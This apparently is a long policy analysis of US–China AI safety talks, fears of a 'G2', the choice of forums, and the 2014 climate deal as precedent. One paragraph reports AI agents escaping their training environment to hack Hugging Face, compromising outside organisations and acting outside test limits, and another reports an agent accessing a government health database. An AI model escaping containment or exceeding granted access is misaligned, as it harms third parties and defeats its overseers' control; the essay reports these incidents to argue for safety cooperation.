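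The talks are only months old, and so far there is no documented case of a government relaxing an AI safeguard because of them. The closest case is Trump's guess that his commerce secretary had held back on the chip company Megaspeed to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, which the department disputes. Most of the visible changes since May 2026 have added or tightened safeguards. In June, a month after the two leaders agreed to talk, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as export-controlled, and the company withdrew them from public release, according to Dodge and Hochberg. An executive order that month set up a classified but voluntary process for evaluating models' hacking abilities. The restrictions on remote access to chips followed in November.

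The US government made its clearest retreats from AI safeguards in 2025, during the gap in official talks. It did so for the sake of innovation and competition, not out of confidence in China, so rivalry has so far weakened American safeguards more than trust has.

The administration could guard against complacency by using the 1963 safeguards as a model. Before accepting a Chinese pledge on AI, it could give Congress a list of the precautions it will keep regardless of the pledge, such as testing its own companies' models, defending power grids and banks against AI-assisted attacks, and watching for large undeclared data centres. Officials who later wanted to drop a precaution would have to explain why in public.

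## The G2 idea and the states left out

A pledge that Washington and Beijing both keep could still be bad for a country that had no part in it. Critics often call such an arrangement a "G2", after the idea that the United States and China should settle major world questions between themselves. The label is about 20 years old, and people have meant different things by it.

### Where the label came from

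C. Fred Bergsten, an American economist who ran a research institute in Washington, proposed an economic G2 in the mid-2000s and made the case for it in *Foreign Affairs* in 2008. The United States had the world's largest external deficit and China the largest surplus, so he wanted the two to consult informally before taking economic questions to larger bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. The G2 would work through those bodies, not replace them. China would gain a share in leadership and take on more responsibility for the international economic system.

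In January 2009 Zbigniew Brzezinski, who had been national security adviser when the United States and China established diplomatic relations, called for an informal G2 with a much wider agenda. It would cover climate change, nuclear proliferation, Iran, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and tension between India and Pakistan. This is closer to what third states fear, because the two governments would be discussing other people's conflicts.

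Wen Jiabao, then China's premier, told European leaders in Prague in May 2009 that two countries could not run the world. In November he told President Barack Obama that China disagreed with the G2 idea because it was still a developing country, followed an independent foreign policy without alliances, and believed that all countries should decide global questions together. Those reasons also served China's interests. A developing country can expect to contribute less to solving global problems than a joint manager of the world can, and poorer states are more likely to trust a China that claims to be one of them.

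Xi's "new type of great power relations", which he explained to Obama in California in June 2013, had three parts: no conflict or confrontation, mutual respect, and win-win cooperation. It described how the two powers should treat each other and gave them no authority over other states. But Beijing takes mutual respect to include respect for its "core interests", including Taiwan, so China's neighbours had reason to see the formula as a US–China bargain about them.

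Trump revived the G2 label in October 2025. Shortly before he met Xi in Busan, South Korea, he posted that "the G2 will be convening shortly", and afterwards he called it his G2 meeting. He seems to have meant little more than a meeting of the two strongest countries. At the start of their talks, Xi said that the two could jointly shoulder their responsibility as major countries, which has some of the substance of a G2 without the name. Jerdén, Tiezzi and colleagues (2026), in *CEIAS Considers*, list recognition as an equal great power among China's longstanding aims. But the G2 name would reduce Beijing's support among the developing countries it hopes to lead.

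### What other states fear

One fear is that if Washington and Beijing agree on what counts as a serious AI incident or on how to test a model, other governments may have to accept the result, because most of the models they use come from those two countries. García Herrero (2026) applies this concern to Europe in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, an openly opinionated forecast. She expects a G2 that manages its own incidents, an American club for allies, a Chinese club for developing countries, and a European Union that regulates products it does not make. The EU's AI Act already provides for model evaluation and incident reporting, but neither Washington nor Beijing is willing to use it.

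Smaller states also fear that a great power will trade away their interests. After the May 2026 summit, Trump said he was holding back an arms package for Taiwan worth about $14 billion and described it as a negotiating chip. Björn Jerdén of the Swedish National China Centre found no publicly confirmed new concession on Taiwan in September. But the AI Dialogue came out of the same summits, and the officials who run it also negotiate on trade, so it is easy to imagine a deal that exchanges a concession on one subject for a concession on another.

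US allies worry about their alliances. Japan Today's *As Trump courts Xi and Putin, Japan and Canada make their own moves*, a Reuters report, quotes a senior Japanese official as saying that Trump's wooing of Xi had reinforced doubts about American commitment. Canada has hedged by extending a tariff deal with Xi through 2028. Japan, which depends on American forces and is on bad terms with Beijing, can't do the same.

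The last fear is that the United States and China will ration AI. If both governments restricted the release of capable models for safety reasons, most countries would have no other supplier. A few have some protection because they control parts of the chip supply. French President Emmanuel Macron told the UN General Assembly that every region should develop its own computing power and language models, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

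### What governments have asked for

In February 2025 the EU, India, Japan, South Korea and China signed the Paris AI summit statement, while the United States and Britain declined. The problem for third states on that occasion was the US refusal to sign rather than a deal between the United States and China.

By September 2026 AI had become a main subject at the UN. Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that it came up in 128 of 194 national statements, against five four years earlier. Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, collected the positions of governments outside China and the Western AI powers, including these:

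| Government | Speaker | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi | Build on the Hiroshima AI Process, an existing set of principles; host an AI summit soon |
| India | Foreign minister S. Jaishankar | Each nation has a right to develop its own models and decide how to use them |
| South Korea | President Lee Jae Myung | A Global AI Hub, so that no country misses the basic benefits |
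| Türkiye | President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan | A UN convention on AI |
| Barbados | Prime Minister Mia Mottley | Rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape" |
| South Africa | Foreign minister Ronald Lamola | An African stake in the rules, linked to Africa's critical minerals |
| Pakistan | Foreign minister Mohammad Ishaq Dar | Slowing AI deserves serious thought but "must not become a new form of gatekeeping" |
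| Nigeria | Vice President Kashim Shettima | No surrender of its technological future "to paranoia" |
| Argentina | President Javier Milei | No regulation in advance of harm |

Many of these governments want a say, but they would use it in different ways. If Washington and Beijing agreed to slow frontier AI, Nigeria and Argentina would have reason to object, while many European governments would be pleased. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen endorsed a slower pace on 16 September. Six days later the Dutch government published a statement in which leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing before release, the sharing of reports on serious incidents, and possibly a new international body. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

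The positions that Jahangir and Hendrix quote include no objections to US–China talks on AI. This is only weak evidence of consent, because most of the speeches came before the two governments announced the AI Dialogue, and diplomats may have kept any complaints private.

### The three-way meeting in Shenzhen

The loudest protests came two months later, over a different issue. On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin held the first summit of the three largest nuclear powers. Japan Today reported that Trump called it "bigger than Yalta", referring to the 1945 meeting where the American, British and Soviet leaders divided Europe into spheres of influence.

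Before the summit, some in Japan feared a Yalta moment, as Japan Today's *Japan worries U.S., China, Russia could cozy up at 3-way summit* (2026) reported. Hours after it, Chancellor Friedrich Merz of Germany told a gathering of Ukraine's allies in Berlin that "a Yalta format will not bring peace", according to Euronews' *Europe rejects 'Yalta 2.0' for Ukraine after Trump meets Putin and Xi* (2026). The allies wanted to prevent the superpowers from dictating terms, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Gipfel im Kanzleramt*. The Japanese government was calmer once it had read the declaration. *Japan Wary of U.S., Russia, China Holding Regular Summits* (2026) reported that an official told the Jiji news agency of relief "that nothing major was decided", but that Japan still worried such summits would become regular.

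The declaration gives some support to fears of great-power bargaining. In it, the three leaders said that state officials should keep their immunity in international courts and warned the International Criminal Court (ICC) not to abuse its jurisdiction. None of the three countries belongs to the court, which has issued a warrant for Putin's arrest. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) quotes Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute in London on this passage: "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer." China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the three countries would continue to coordinate at working level.

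However, the declaration did not mention the wars in Ukraine or Iran, and Putin said that nobody would have to comply with it. The accounts in The Korea Times and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit* (2026) list no commitment on AI, which Trump and Xi discussed in their own meeting that day. The European and Japanese reactions are therefore good evidence of distrust in the wider relationship between the great powers, but almost none of opposition to AI talks. Russia's presence also supports this reading, since it was there for its nuclear arsenal, not its AI models.

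### Has any AI exchange bound or harmed a third state?

No US–China exchange on AI has bound another country. Under international law, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, and the two governments have not signed a treaty on AI. Their 2024 statement on nuclear weapons concerned their own decisions. Their November 2026 understanding on human involvement in military operations restrains only the two governments, and might protect a country where one of them was fighting.

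There is no documented case of harm to third states either. The closest case is the American chip rule of November 2026, which imposed costs on several of them, but it came from Washington's rivalry with Beijing, not from an agreement between the two.

A bilateral deal may also harm other states by leaving them out. On 23 September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on that week connects only their two governments. Under that agreement, the United States would have to warn China of a similar accident, but not Australia. Australia is no worse off than before, since it had no place in such a channel to lose, but an ally might reasonably resent being told after China.

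The two official sessions and a few leaders' meetings held so far have produced no binding text and have not harmed others. But a limit on training or publishing models would affect everyone else by changing what they could buy or download.

### What others gain

Accidents at American and Chinese companies already affect outsiders. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists several from the summer of 2026. A swarm of OpenAI models broke out of its training environment and hacked the model platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organisations. Evaluators also found Moonshot's Kimi K3 acting outside the limits of a test. If talks led both countries' developers to contain their agents better, potential victims in countries left out of the talks would benefit too. Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI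 Dialogue*, similarly argue that joint research on problems such as deepfakes could help the global community as well as the two countries.

The benefit has a limit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an accident would cause losses of 60 for the United States and China combined and 40 for the rest of the world. A precaution that cuts the chance of the accident by ten percentage points reduces expected losses by 6 for the two countries and 4 for everyone else. If the precaution costs 5, the two will adopt it and the others will gain 4 without paying. If it costs 8, two governments that count only their own losses will reject it, although it would save the world 10. Third states therefore have good reason to welcome the talks and to want a voice in them.

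Some have acted as if they agree. Britain invited both powers to Bletchley Park in 2023, despite domestic objections to including China. South Korea hosted the 2025 APEC summit, where members including both powers adopted a joint AI initiative. Explicit requests for two-country talks are harder to find. The clearest appeal came from António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, who in September 2026 urged the countries at the forefront of AI to strengthen dialogue and trust. He does not speak for any one state, and he also wanted a multilateral framework. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) makes the practical point in its title that a worldwide approach has little chance if the two largest developers stay out.

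### Remedies and what they cost

Briefing allies is the easiest remedy. After the Shenzhen summit, Trump phoned Takaichi from his plane and spent 20 minutes telling her about his meetings with Putin and Xi, according to Japan Today's *Trump briefs Takaichi on trilateral summit with Xi, Putin*. The call came too late to change anything, because the three leaders had already issued their warning to the ICC, whose president is Japanese. Takaichi could only note that Tokyo's position was different.

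Briefing allies before talks can affect the outcome. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated alone over intermediate-range missiles, many of which threatened Europe and Asia. Washington consulted its NATO allies regularly, and Prime Minister Yasuhiro Nakasone of Japan pressed President Ronald Reagan not to let Moscow keep such missiles in Asia. The 1987 treaty banned them worldwide. Nakasone's pressure was one reason, and another was that a complete ban was easier to verify. Early consultation takes time, risks leaks and gives allies a chance to obstruct. It may also lead Beijing to suspect that it is really negotiating with a coalition. China would face the same problems if it consulted the members of the AI organisation it launched in July.

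The two governments could instead discuss only risks that lie mainly between them, such as one side mistaking the other's accident for an attack. This would protect third states from rules made without them, but it would leave out much of what makes talks worthwhile, including open-weight models and criminal misuse, which affect every country. Even an escaped AI agent may pass through servers in several countries before it reaches China.

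Admitting observers would give other states direct knowledge of the talks, but it would make the two sides much less candid. Officials who hesitate to describe a failed safeguard to one rival will say less in front of six other delegations. The two sides would also have to agree on whom to invite, and Washington's first choice might be Britain or Japan while Beijing's might be Pakistan. These problems would be smaller if the two sides let a few foreign engineers watch an exercise based on an invented incident but kept them out of the political sessions.

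Reporting to a wider forum has fewer drawbacks. After each round, the two governments could tell all UN members which subjects they had discussed, which definitions they had agreed on and when they would meet again. They could do this at the next UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in New York on 3–4 May 2027. But public reporting encourages officials to produce something that looks good, and the White House may resist even this much. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. His officials would have to persuade him that reporting on the talks would not put AI under international control.

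The most useful addition would be a promise that if either government learned that a runaway system had entered a third country's networks, it would warn that country as well as the other power. Part of the system for doing this may soon exist. In November nine governments, including Japan, France, Britain and Canada, signed the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which commits them to sharing information, giving early warning and exploring a cooperation mechanism. The United States and China did not sign, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did. Passing on warnings would spread knowledge of weaknesses to more people, so the first message should be brief. Warnings would also work better if everyone agreed on what counts as an incident. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that the computer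 scientist Yoshua Bengio asked the Security Council for a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism.

### How exclusion shows itself early

Other governments will probably notice that they are being left out of the process before they see an agreement that excludes them. An ally might have to learn what the two sides discussed from a readout or from journalists, even though its diplomats had asked for a briefing. Washington and Beijing could bring a finished definition to a UN meeting and refuse to change it. One of them might also warn the other about a threat to a third country's hospital or bank days before the victim finds out.

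Officials should also worry if a draft agreement covers data centres or companies in a country that is not part of the talks, or if an AI concession coincides with a decision about Taiwan. The timing alone proves little, because summits bundle many announcements together, but the government concerned would be right to ask whether the two are linked.

Wider meetings may also shrink to make room for US–China talks. The G20 summit in Miami, with its reportedly shortened agenda, may already be an example. If the AI Dialogue meets there while the other members have no AI discussion of their own, those members will have a concrete reason to complain about a G2.

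## Choosing between a bilateral channel and multilateral forums

Governments that worry about a G2 usually want to discuss AI risk in a multilateral forum. By late 2026 they had at least six to choose from. Only some of these include both the United States and China, and none can compel either government to do anything.

### The venues in late 2026

| Venue | Members | Powers | Recent result | Do Washington and Beijing both take part? |
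|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Dialogue | United States and China | Only what both agree to | Agreement on the incident channel, September 2026 | Yes |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity | Publishes assessments | First report, summer 2026 | Experts from both do, but Washington voted against the panel's appointment |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all 193 UN members | Discussion only | Co-chairs' summary of the July 2026 session | Both may, but Washington rejects UN control of AI |
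| AI summits | Governments the host invites | Voluntary declarations | New Delhi declaration, February 2026, with more than 80 governments | Yes |
| Network of national AI safety and security institutes | Ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU | Develops and compares tests | Joint tests of AI agents, 2025 | Only Washington |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 38 founding members, including China, Russia and Brazil | Decisions by vote, on civilian AI only | China's ratification, November 2026 | Only Beijing |
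| Summits on military AI | Governments the host invites | Voluntary declarations | A text that 35 of 85 governments endorsed, February 2026 | Both attended and neither endorsed the text |

The Global Dialogue has the widest reach. UN secretary-general António Guterres said at its opening that it "gives every country a seat at the table", according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. The recurring themes were unequal access to AI, infrastructure, human rights and the protection of children. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) likewise describes a meeting about the growing gap between the two AI superpowers and everyone else. ITU reported that AI safety and human oversight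 were also on the programme, but the themes extend well beyond the security risks on the US–China agenda, such as criminal misuse and runaway agents. It is reasonable for countries without frontier developers to emphasise access, but this shows that including more countries can change a meeting's subject as well as weaken its conclusions.

WAICO, the organisation China launched in July 2026, goes further in the same direction. CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* observes that WAICO treats safety and governance as a matter of giving AI capabilities to states that lack them. Twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement on 16 July, and others, including Iran, Sudan and Vietnam, signed later. Xinhua reported that by November WAICO had 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify. The agreement needs only three ratifications to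 take effect.

On paper, WAICO has more authority than the UN dialogue. Magliveras (2026), an international lawyer who analysed the agreement article by article, notes that its governing council must seek consensus but, failing that, can decide by two-thirds of the members present and voting. A quorum is two-thirds of the members, so if all 38 founders ratified, 26 could hold a session and 18 of them could carry a decision. The agreement tasks the organisation with aligning governance rules and technical standards. Any state may join, but a member that dislikes the rules can leave after a year's notice.

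The AI safety institutes have the most technical knowledge. Their network has run several joint exercises to find out why two teams testing the same model get different results. China has had a counterpart body since 2025 but does not belong to the network.

Multilateral forums are weakest on military AI. China-US Focus noted in 2024 that Beijing had declined to sign an American-written declaration on responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 other governments supported. In February 2026, Washington also declined to endorse the text of the latest military AI summit, held in A Coruña, Spain. Both countries take part in separate UN talks on autonomous weapons, but those talks work by consensus, so any participant can block a result.

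### How the venues compare

The scores below run from 1 (poor) to 5 (good) and are judgements based on the record so far. Coverage means the share of frontier AI developed in countries whose governments take an active part. Acceptance means how readily other states would go along with a result. Resilience means how likely the venue is to keep working when US–China relations worsen.

| Venue | Speed | Secrecy | Technical depth | Coverage | Acceptance | Resilience |
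|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Dialogue | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| AI summits | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Institute network | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| WAICO | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Military AI talks | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The AI Dialogue scores 4 for speed because Bessent proposed incident alerts on 20 September and the presidents agreed on a channel within a week. Its low score for technical depth would be the easiest to raise if the two sides sent people who test models. Resilience is harder to improve. Fudan University points out that the second round of the Biden-era dialogue never reached the agenda in 2025. After the Shenzhen summit, analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected new American chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington to test the truce. It helps that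 the two sides kept chip export controls out of the New York discussion of alerts, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. A quarrel over chips therefore need not start in the Dialogue, though it can still spread there.

WAICO and the institute network score well for resilience only because each has just one of the two countries as a member, so a US–China dispute leaves it intact. The summits' score has stronger evidence behind it, since China attended the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 while its military contacts with Washington were still suspended.

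Adding up the rows would be misleading, because a venue where talks cannot be kept confidential is useless for some tasks, however well it does on everything else.

### Depth against breadth

In a 1996 article on treaty compliance, political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom defined the depth of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States can therefore comply perfectly with a treaty that changes nothing, because it requires only what they already intended to do.

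Agreements usually get weaker as membership grows, because when everyone must consent, the terms can be no stricter than the least willing member will accept. Suppose that Washington and Beijing would each accept eight weeks of testing before a company releases a frontier model, and that together they cover 90% of frontier capability. The average delay across all frontier AI would be 7.2 weeks. If all states instead negotiated by consensus and the least willing would accept only one week, the agreement would cover 100% of frontier AI, but the average delay would fall to one week.

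Broad participation matters more when the danger can arise in any country. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would add little to most governments' obligations, since a treaty already prohibits them from having such weapons. But its value depends on leaving no country where a group could develop the weapons undisturbed.

The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention shows that making a treaty less demanding does not guarantee that many states will join it. The convention imposes legal duties on states that ratify it, but ENSURED, a research project on global governance, describes trade-offs that the negotiators made to reach consensus, such as leaving out national security. By August 2026, according to Magliveras, fewer than half of the eligible states had signed the convention and none had ratified it.

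Downs, Rocke and Barsoom proposed a way to get both deep cooperation and wide membership in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). The states keenest to cooperate begin alone and set a demanding standard, then admit others as they become willing to meet it. Cooperation ends up deeper than if everyone had started together. This supports starting with a small group, but not clearly with the United States and China. On AI, the keenest states are the 21, most of them European, that joined the Dutch call for mandatory testing in September. Washington and Beijing matter because of their size, so the case for starting with them needs a different theory.

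### The smallest group that gains

The economist Thomas Schelling began a 1973 essay with ice hockey players, most of whom preferred a game in which everyone wore a helmet, though few would wear one alone. He asked for the smallest group that would gain from restraint even if nobody else joined. Any smaller group loses by trying, while larger groups also gain, though the outsiders do better still.

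Schelling's players were all alike, so he could simply count heads. States differ in size, so the useful measure is the share of frontier capability the group covers. Suppose that restraint costs each member 6 and returns 10 times the share covered. If the share is *S*, each member gets

10*S* − 6

and an outsider gets 10*S* without paying anything. A group breaks even when *S* is 60%. Give the United States 55% of frontier capability, China 35% and everyone else 10%. The figures are invented.

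| Who restrains itself | Share covered | United States gets | China gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| United States alone | 55% | −0.5 | 5.5 |
| China alone | 35% | 3.5 | −2.5 |
| Both | 90% | 3 | 3 |
| The willing third states only | At most 10% | At most 1 | At most 1 |

The United States and China would each lose by exercising restraint alone, but both would gain if they did it together. Other states cannot benefit from restraint by themselves, however willing they are. Even if they all acted as one state, they would give up 6 units to gain 1.

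Two governments are enough to make restraint worthwhile, but they still need verification because each could gain by cheating. If China complies, the United States would get 3.5 by quietly dropping out and only 3 by staying in. China would gain more by cheating, getting 5.5 instead of 3, because a smaller country loses less of the common benefit when it cheats. The deal holds only if each side expects the other to notice cheating and stop complying. China would then gain 2.5 for every year it cheated undetected and lose 3 for every year after the deal collapsed.

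The result also depends on the joint share. If it falls from 90% to 60%, because a third country catches up or developers publish capable open-weight models, each member's net gain falls to 10 × 0.6 − 6 = 0. Below 60%, two governments that kept restraining themselves would each take a net loss while everyone else benefited.

The result also depends on how the American share is measured. The United States has about 72% of the world's AI computing power, and at that share it would gain 1.2 by acting alone. Computing power probably overstates the American lead in models, but an official who believes the higher figure has less reason to seek Beijing's cooperation.

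Cost matters even more. If a measure costs each member only 1, the break-even share drops to 10%, and a country with 35% gains by adopting it whatever the others do. Low-cost measures, such as testing a company's own models for obvious flaws, don't need an agreement. Negotiators should save the two-country channel for measures that neither side would take alone.

### Which task belongs where

| Task | What it needs most | Where to start | How to widen it |
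|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis warnings | Speed and secrecy | Incident channel | Warn other countries whose networks are affected |
| Shared testing methods | Technical depth | Institute staff, under the AI Dialogue | Share methods with the institute network |
| Norms for all states | Coverage and acceptance | UN and AI summits | The UN is already open to all; summit hosts can invite more governments |
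| Limits on development | Coverage of frontier AI and verification | United States, China and the chip suppliers | Admit each new frontier state |

The incident channel is the best place for crisis warnings. A warning sent through a UN committee first would arrive too late, and many governments would learn of a weakness before anyone had fixed it. The AI Dialogue is also the only existing venue where each side can ask the other in private whether an attack was deliberate.

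Testing methods are a harder case because the best forum for them, the institute network, excludes China. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) says Bessent wants the AI Dialogue to cover testing methods, along with ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". An American and a Chinese institute could begin by separately testing the same open-weight model and comparing scores. Both can download it, so neither has to give the other access to a closed model, and each can keep its elicitation techniques private. If the scores differ widely, the two teams can discuss why. American staff could then share the lessons with the institute network without China joining it.

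Norms for all states should be negotiated at the UN, even though the resulting texts will be shallow, because poorer countries are more likely to follow a rule they helped to write. The UN's scientific panel can also describe a risk in terms that neither Washington nor Beijing drafted, which makes it harder for either to dismiss the description as the other's propaganda.

Governments cannot yet negotiate serious limits on AI development because nobody can verify compliance well enough. Once verification is good enough, the US and China would have to agree first, since no limit would be worthwhile without them. They would also need to involve the chip suppliers (Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands) early. The UN could endorse a limit later, but it would be a poor place to negotiate technical details such as how many chips an inspector may count.

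### Starting with everyone

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a good case for starting multilaterally at the UN Security Council in September 2026. Roytburg reports that Amodei would begin with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build systems to verify each other's commitments, followed by a global alert system. Each step makes the next easier, and none depends on whether Trump and Xi are on good terms that month. China has long said it wants the UN to have the main role, so Beijing would find it awkward to reject the outcome as an American scheme.

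Trump is the main obstacle to working through multilateral forums. The General Assembly can pass a resolution over American objections, but in the Schelling example the rest of the world, including China, has only 45% of frontier capability and would be worse off restraining itself without the United States. Multilateral forums are also slow. UN members promised a global dialogue on AI in September 2024 and held its first two-day session 22 months later. Chinese models take about seven months to catch up with American ones, so they could have done so three times in that period.

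Multilateral talks are most likely to fail by having every government sign an agreement that commits them to nothing new. Governments that wanted more can then no longer argue that the subject is being neglected.

### Starting with two

National governments already struggle to keep up with AI, and R. David Edelman, who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, thinks international organisations might struggle even more. In a conversation for Brookings, he said he expects US–China talks to stay at the forefront of the global discussion because the two countries have the most to gain and lose. In the hallways of a UN conference in Geneva, he heard someone call for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. He called the idea powerful but doubted that any one organisation could handle so many different concerns.

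The case for a bilateral channel is convincing for crisis warnings but weaker for rules that affect everyone. A single quarrel can stop all progress, as happened to several channels in 2022. One side may also use the talks to export its own rules. Fudan University reports that in May, Bessent spoke of putting "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and then rolling them out to the world. Beijing has no reason to help with that, and third states would be accepting standards that neither they nor China had shaped. Finally, if the two countries' joint share of frontier AI shrinks and they do not admit new members to their agreement, they will either abandon the restraint or keep accepting its limits without benefit.

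### Running both

Edelman favours "interlocking" levels of governance, and matching tasks to venues also suggests that a government need not choose one forum for everything. The two-country channel can handle warnings while the UN works on norms, and if the AI Dialogue lapses again, the scientific panel will still publish its reports. The United States and China took a roughly similar approach on climate, announcing their own targets in 2014 before nearly every country adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015.

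Using both a bilateral channel and multilateral forums has its own risks. Either government can avoid an awkward subject while appearing cooperative. China can tell the United States that the subject belongs at the UN, and the United States can tell the UN that it is already discussing the subject with China. Different forums may also adopt different definitions. If an escaped AI agent counts as a serious incident under one agreement but not another, the official on duty may spend the first hours of a crisis working out whom to tell.

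Rival groups of countries could do even more damage. In November 2026 the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. When a reporter asked whether it would affect the coming Shenzhen summit, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that nobody should divide AI by ideology or form closed, exclusive circles, according to China News Service. China had launched WAICO only four months earlier. WAICO is open to all states, which supports Mao's point, but its members may still end up with Chinese standards while American partners adopt American ones. The AI Dialogue would then have to reconcile two sets of finished standards, which is much harder than comparing drafts.

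Officials can limit these problems by assigning each task to one lead venue in writing. They should start with the definition of a serious AI incident, because the incident channel needs one now and every other forum will need one soon. Washington and Beijing could agree on a provisional definition, use it for a year, and ask the UN panel's scientists and other governments to suggest changes before making it permanent. The two governments would then have a working definition if an emergency occurred in the meantime.

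## The 2014 climate announcement as a model

In November 2014, President Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced in Beijing what their countries would do about climate change. Thirteen months later, nearly every government in the world adopted the Paris Agreement, which uses a phrase that the two countries had agreed on first. People who want the United States and China to go first on AI can cite this as a case where two countries acted and others followed. Its value as a precedent depends on how much the announcement caused and on whether AI resembles climate change in the ways that mattered.

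### From Copenhagen to Beijing

The UN climate convention of 1992 listed the rich countries in an annex and gave all countries "common but differentiated responsibilities". The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 then set emissions limits only for the rich countries, and it set no date for fast-growing countries such as China to accept limits of their own. Because of this division, which American negotiators called the firewall, the protocol had no chance of approval in the US Senate.

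At the Copenhagen conference in December 2009, governments hoped for a treaty that would cover every country and nearly left with nothing. Todd Stern, then the American climate envoy, recounts the talks in a Georgetown University interview, *Todd Stern* (2019). Someone leaked a Danish draft in the first days, angering developing countries that hadn't known it existed. On the last day, Obama walked uninvited into a meeting of China, India, Brazil and South Africa, where Premier Wen Jiabao accepted some international review of developing countries' emissions reports. Wen's own negotiator, Xie Zhenhua, protested so loudly that Obama asked what he was saying. Wen answered, "Not important," according to Stern's account, quoted by the University of Chicago. The full conference then refused to adopt the accord and only took note of it. Many delegates saw it as a deal that a few large emitters had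 made for themselves.

Stern and Xie rebuilt cooperation, starting with smaller projects and agreements. In 2013 the two governments set up a climate working group for practical projects such as cleaner vehicles and smarter power grids. That June, Obama and Xi also agreed to work towards reducing hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used in air conditioners, through the Montreal Protocol, the existing ozone treaty. Manufacturers had introduced HFCs to protect the ozone layer before people realised how strongly they warm the climate. This smaller deal also spread to other countries. In 2016 the treaty's members adopted binding cuts, which more than 160 countries have since ratified.

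In January 2014 Secretary of State John Kerry asked Stern what to do next. Someone on Stern's team suggested that the two countries jointly announce their targets for Paris. Stern liked the idea but doubted that China would want to appear alongside the United States while negotiating as a developing country. Kerry raised it with Xi in February, and the Chinese were open to it. Each government had to find the other's target respectable enough to announce alongside its own. The negotiations went on for about nine months without leaking.

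The two presidents published the result on 12 November. In the *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014), the United States said it intended to cut its emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. China said it intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030, and to get around 20% of its energy from non-fossil sources by then. Neither country's targets were legally binding. The Chicago Sun-Times' *U.S., China unveil climate change pact* (2014) reported that Mitch McConnell, who was about to become Senate majority leader, called the deal an "unrealistic plan".

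### How the wording reached Paris

Under the Paris Agreement, each country writes its own target, called a nationally determined contribution. The Beijing announcement showed how this could work, with a rich country and a developing one presenting their targets together. The United States promised to cut its total emissions, and China promised a date by which its emissions would peak. China still promised less than the United States, but it was no longer exempt from setting a target.

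The announcement also supplied a way around the firewall. A month later, the UN conference in Lima ran a day over because developing countries wanted those classed as rich in 1992 to commit first. Stern and Xie met on the Saturday afternoon and offered the conference a line from the announcement, as King reported in *Warming relationship between superpowers key as countries work towards global emissions deal*. Beijing Review's *Looking Back at Xi's Displomacy* (2014) gives more credit to the conference's Peruvian president, Manuel Pulgar-Vidal, but also traces the wording to the announcement.

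| Text | Addition to "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities" |
|---|---|
| UN climate convention, 1992 | None |
| US–China announcement, November 2014 | "in light of different national circumstances" |
| Lima decision, paragraph 3, December 2014 | "in light of different national circumstances" |
| Paris Agreement, Articles 2.2 and 4.3, December 2015 | "in the light of different national circumstances" |

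A country's circumstances change as it grows richer, so the six added words let other governments expect more of it over time, which the 1992 list could not do. But people read the phrase in opposite ways. Jacobs (2014) wrote that "the firewall has been breached". A research centre inside China's planning ministry called the November text a victory for the old principle, according to the Foreign Policy Centre, a British think tank. India's environment minister told reporters in Lima that he had what he wanted. The words probably succeeded because each side could claim them as a win.

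Some critics thought poorer countries had lost out. Common Dreams' *Why the U.S.-China Climate Deal Is Bad News for Climate Activists* (2015) argued that the phrase let the big emitters spread the blame for emissions that were mostly their own, and that many developing countries felt they had no choice but to sign. This is the G2 complaint applied to climate, and it has some force. China also helped block a pre-Paris review of national targets that the most vulnerable countries wanted.

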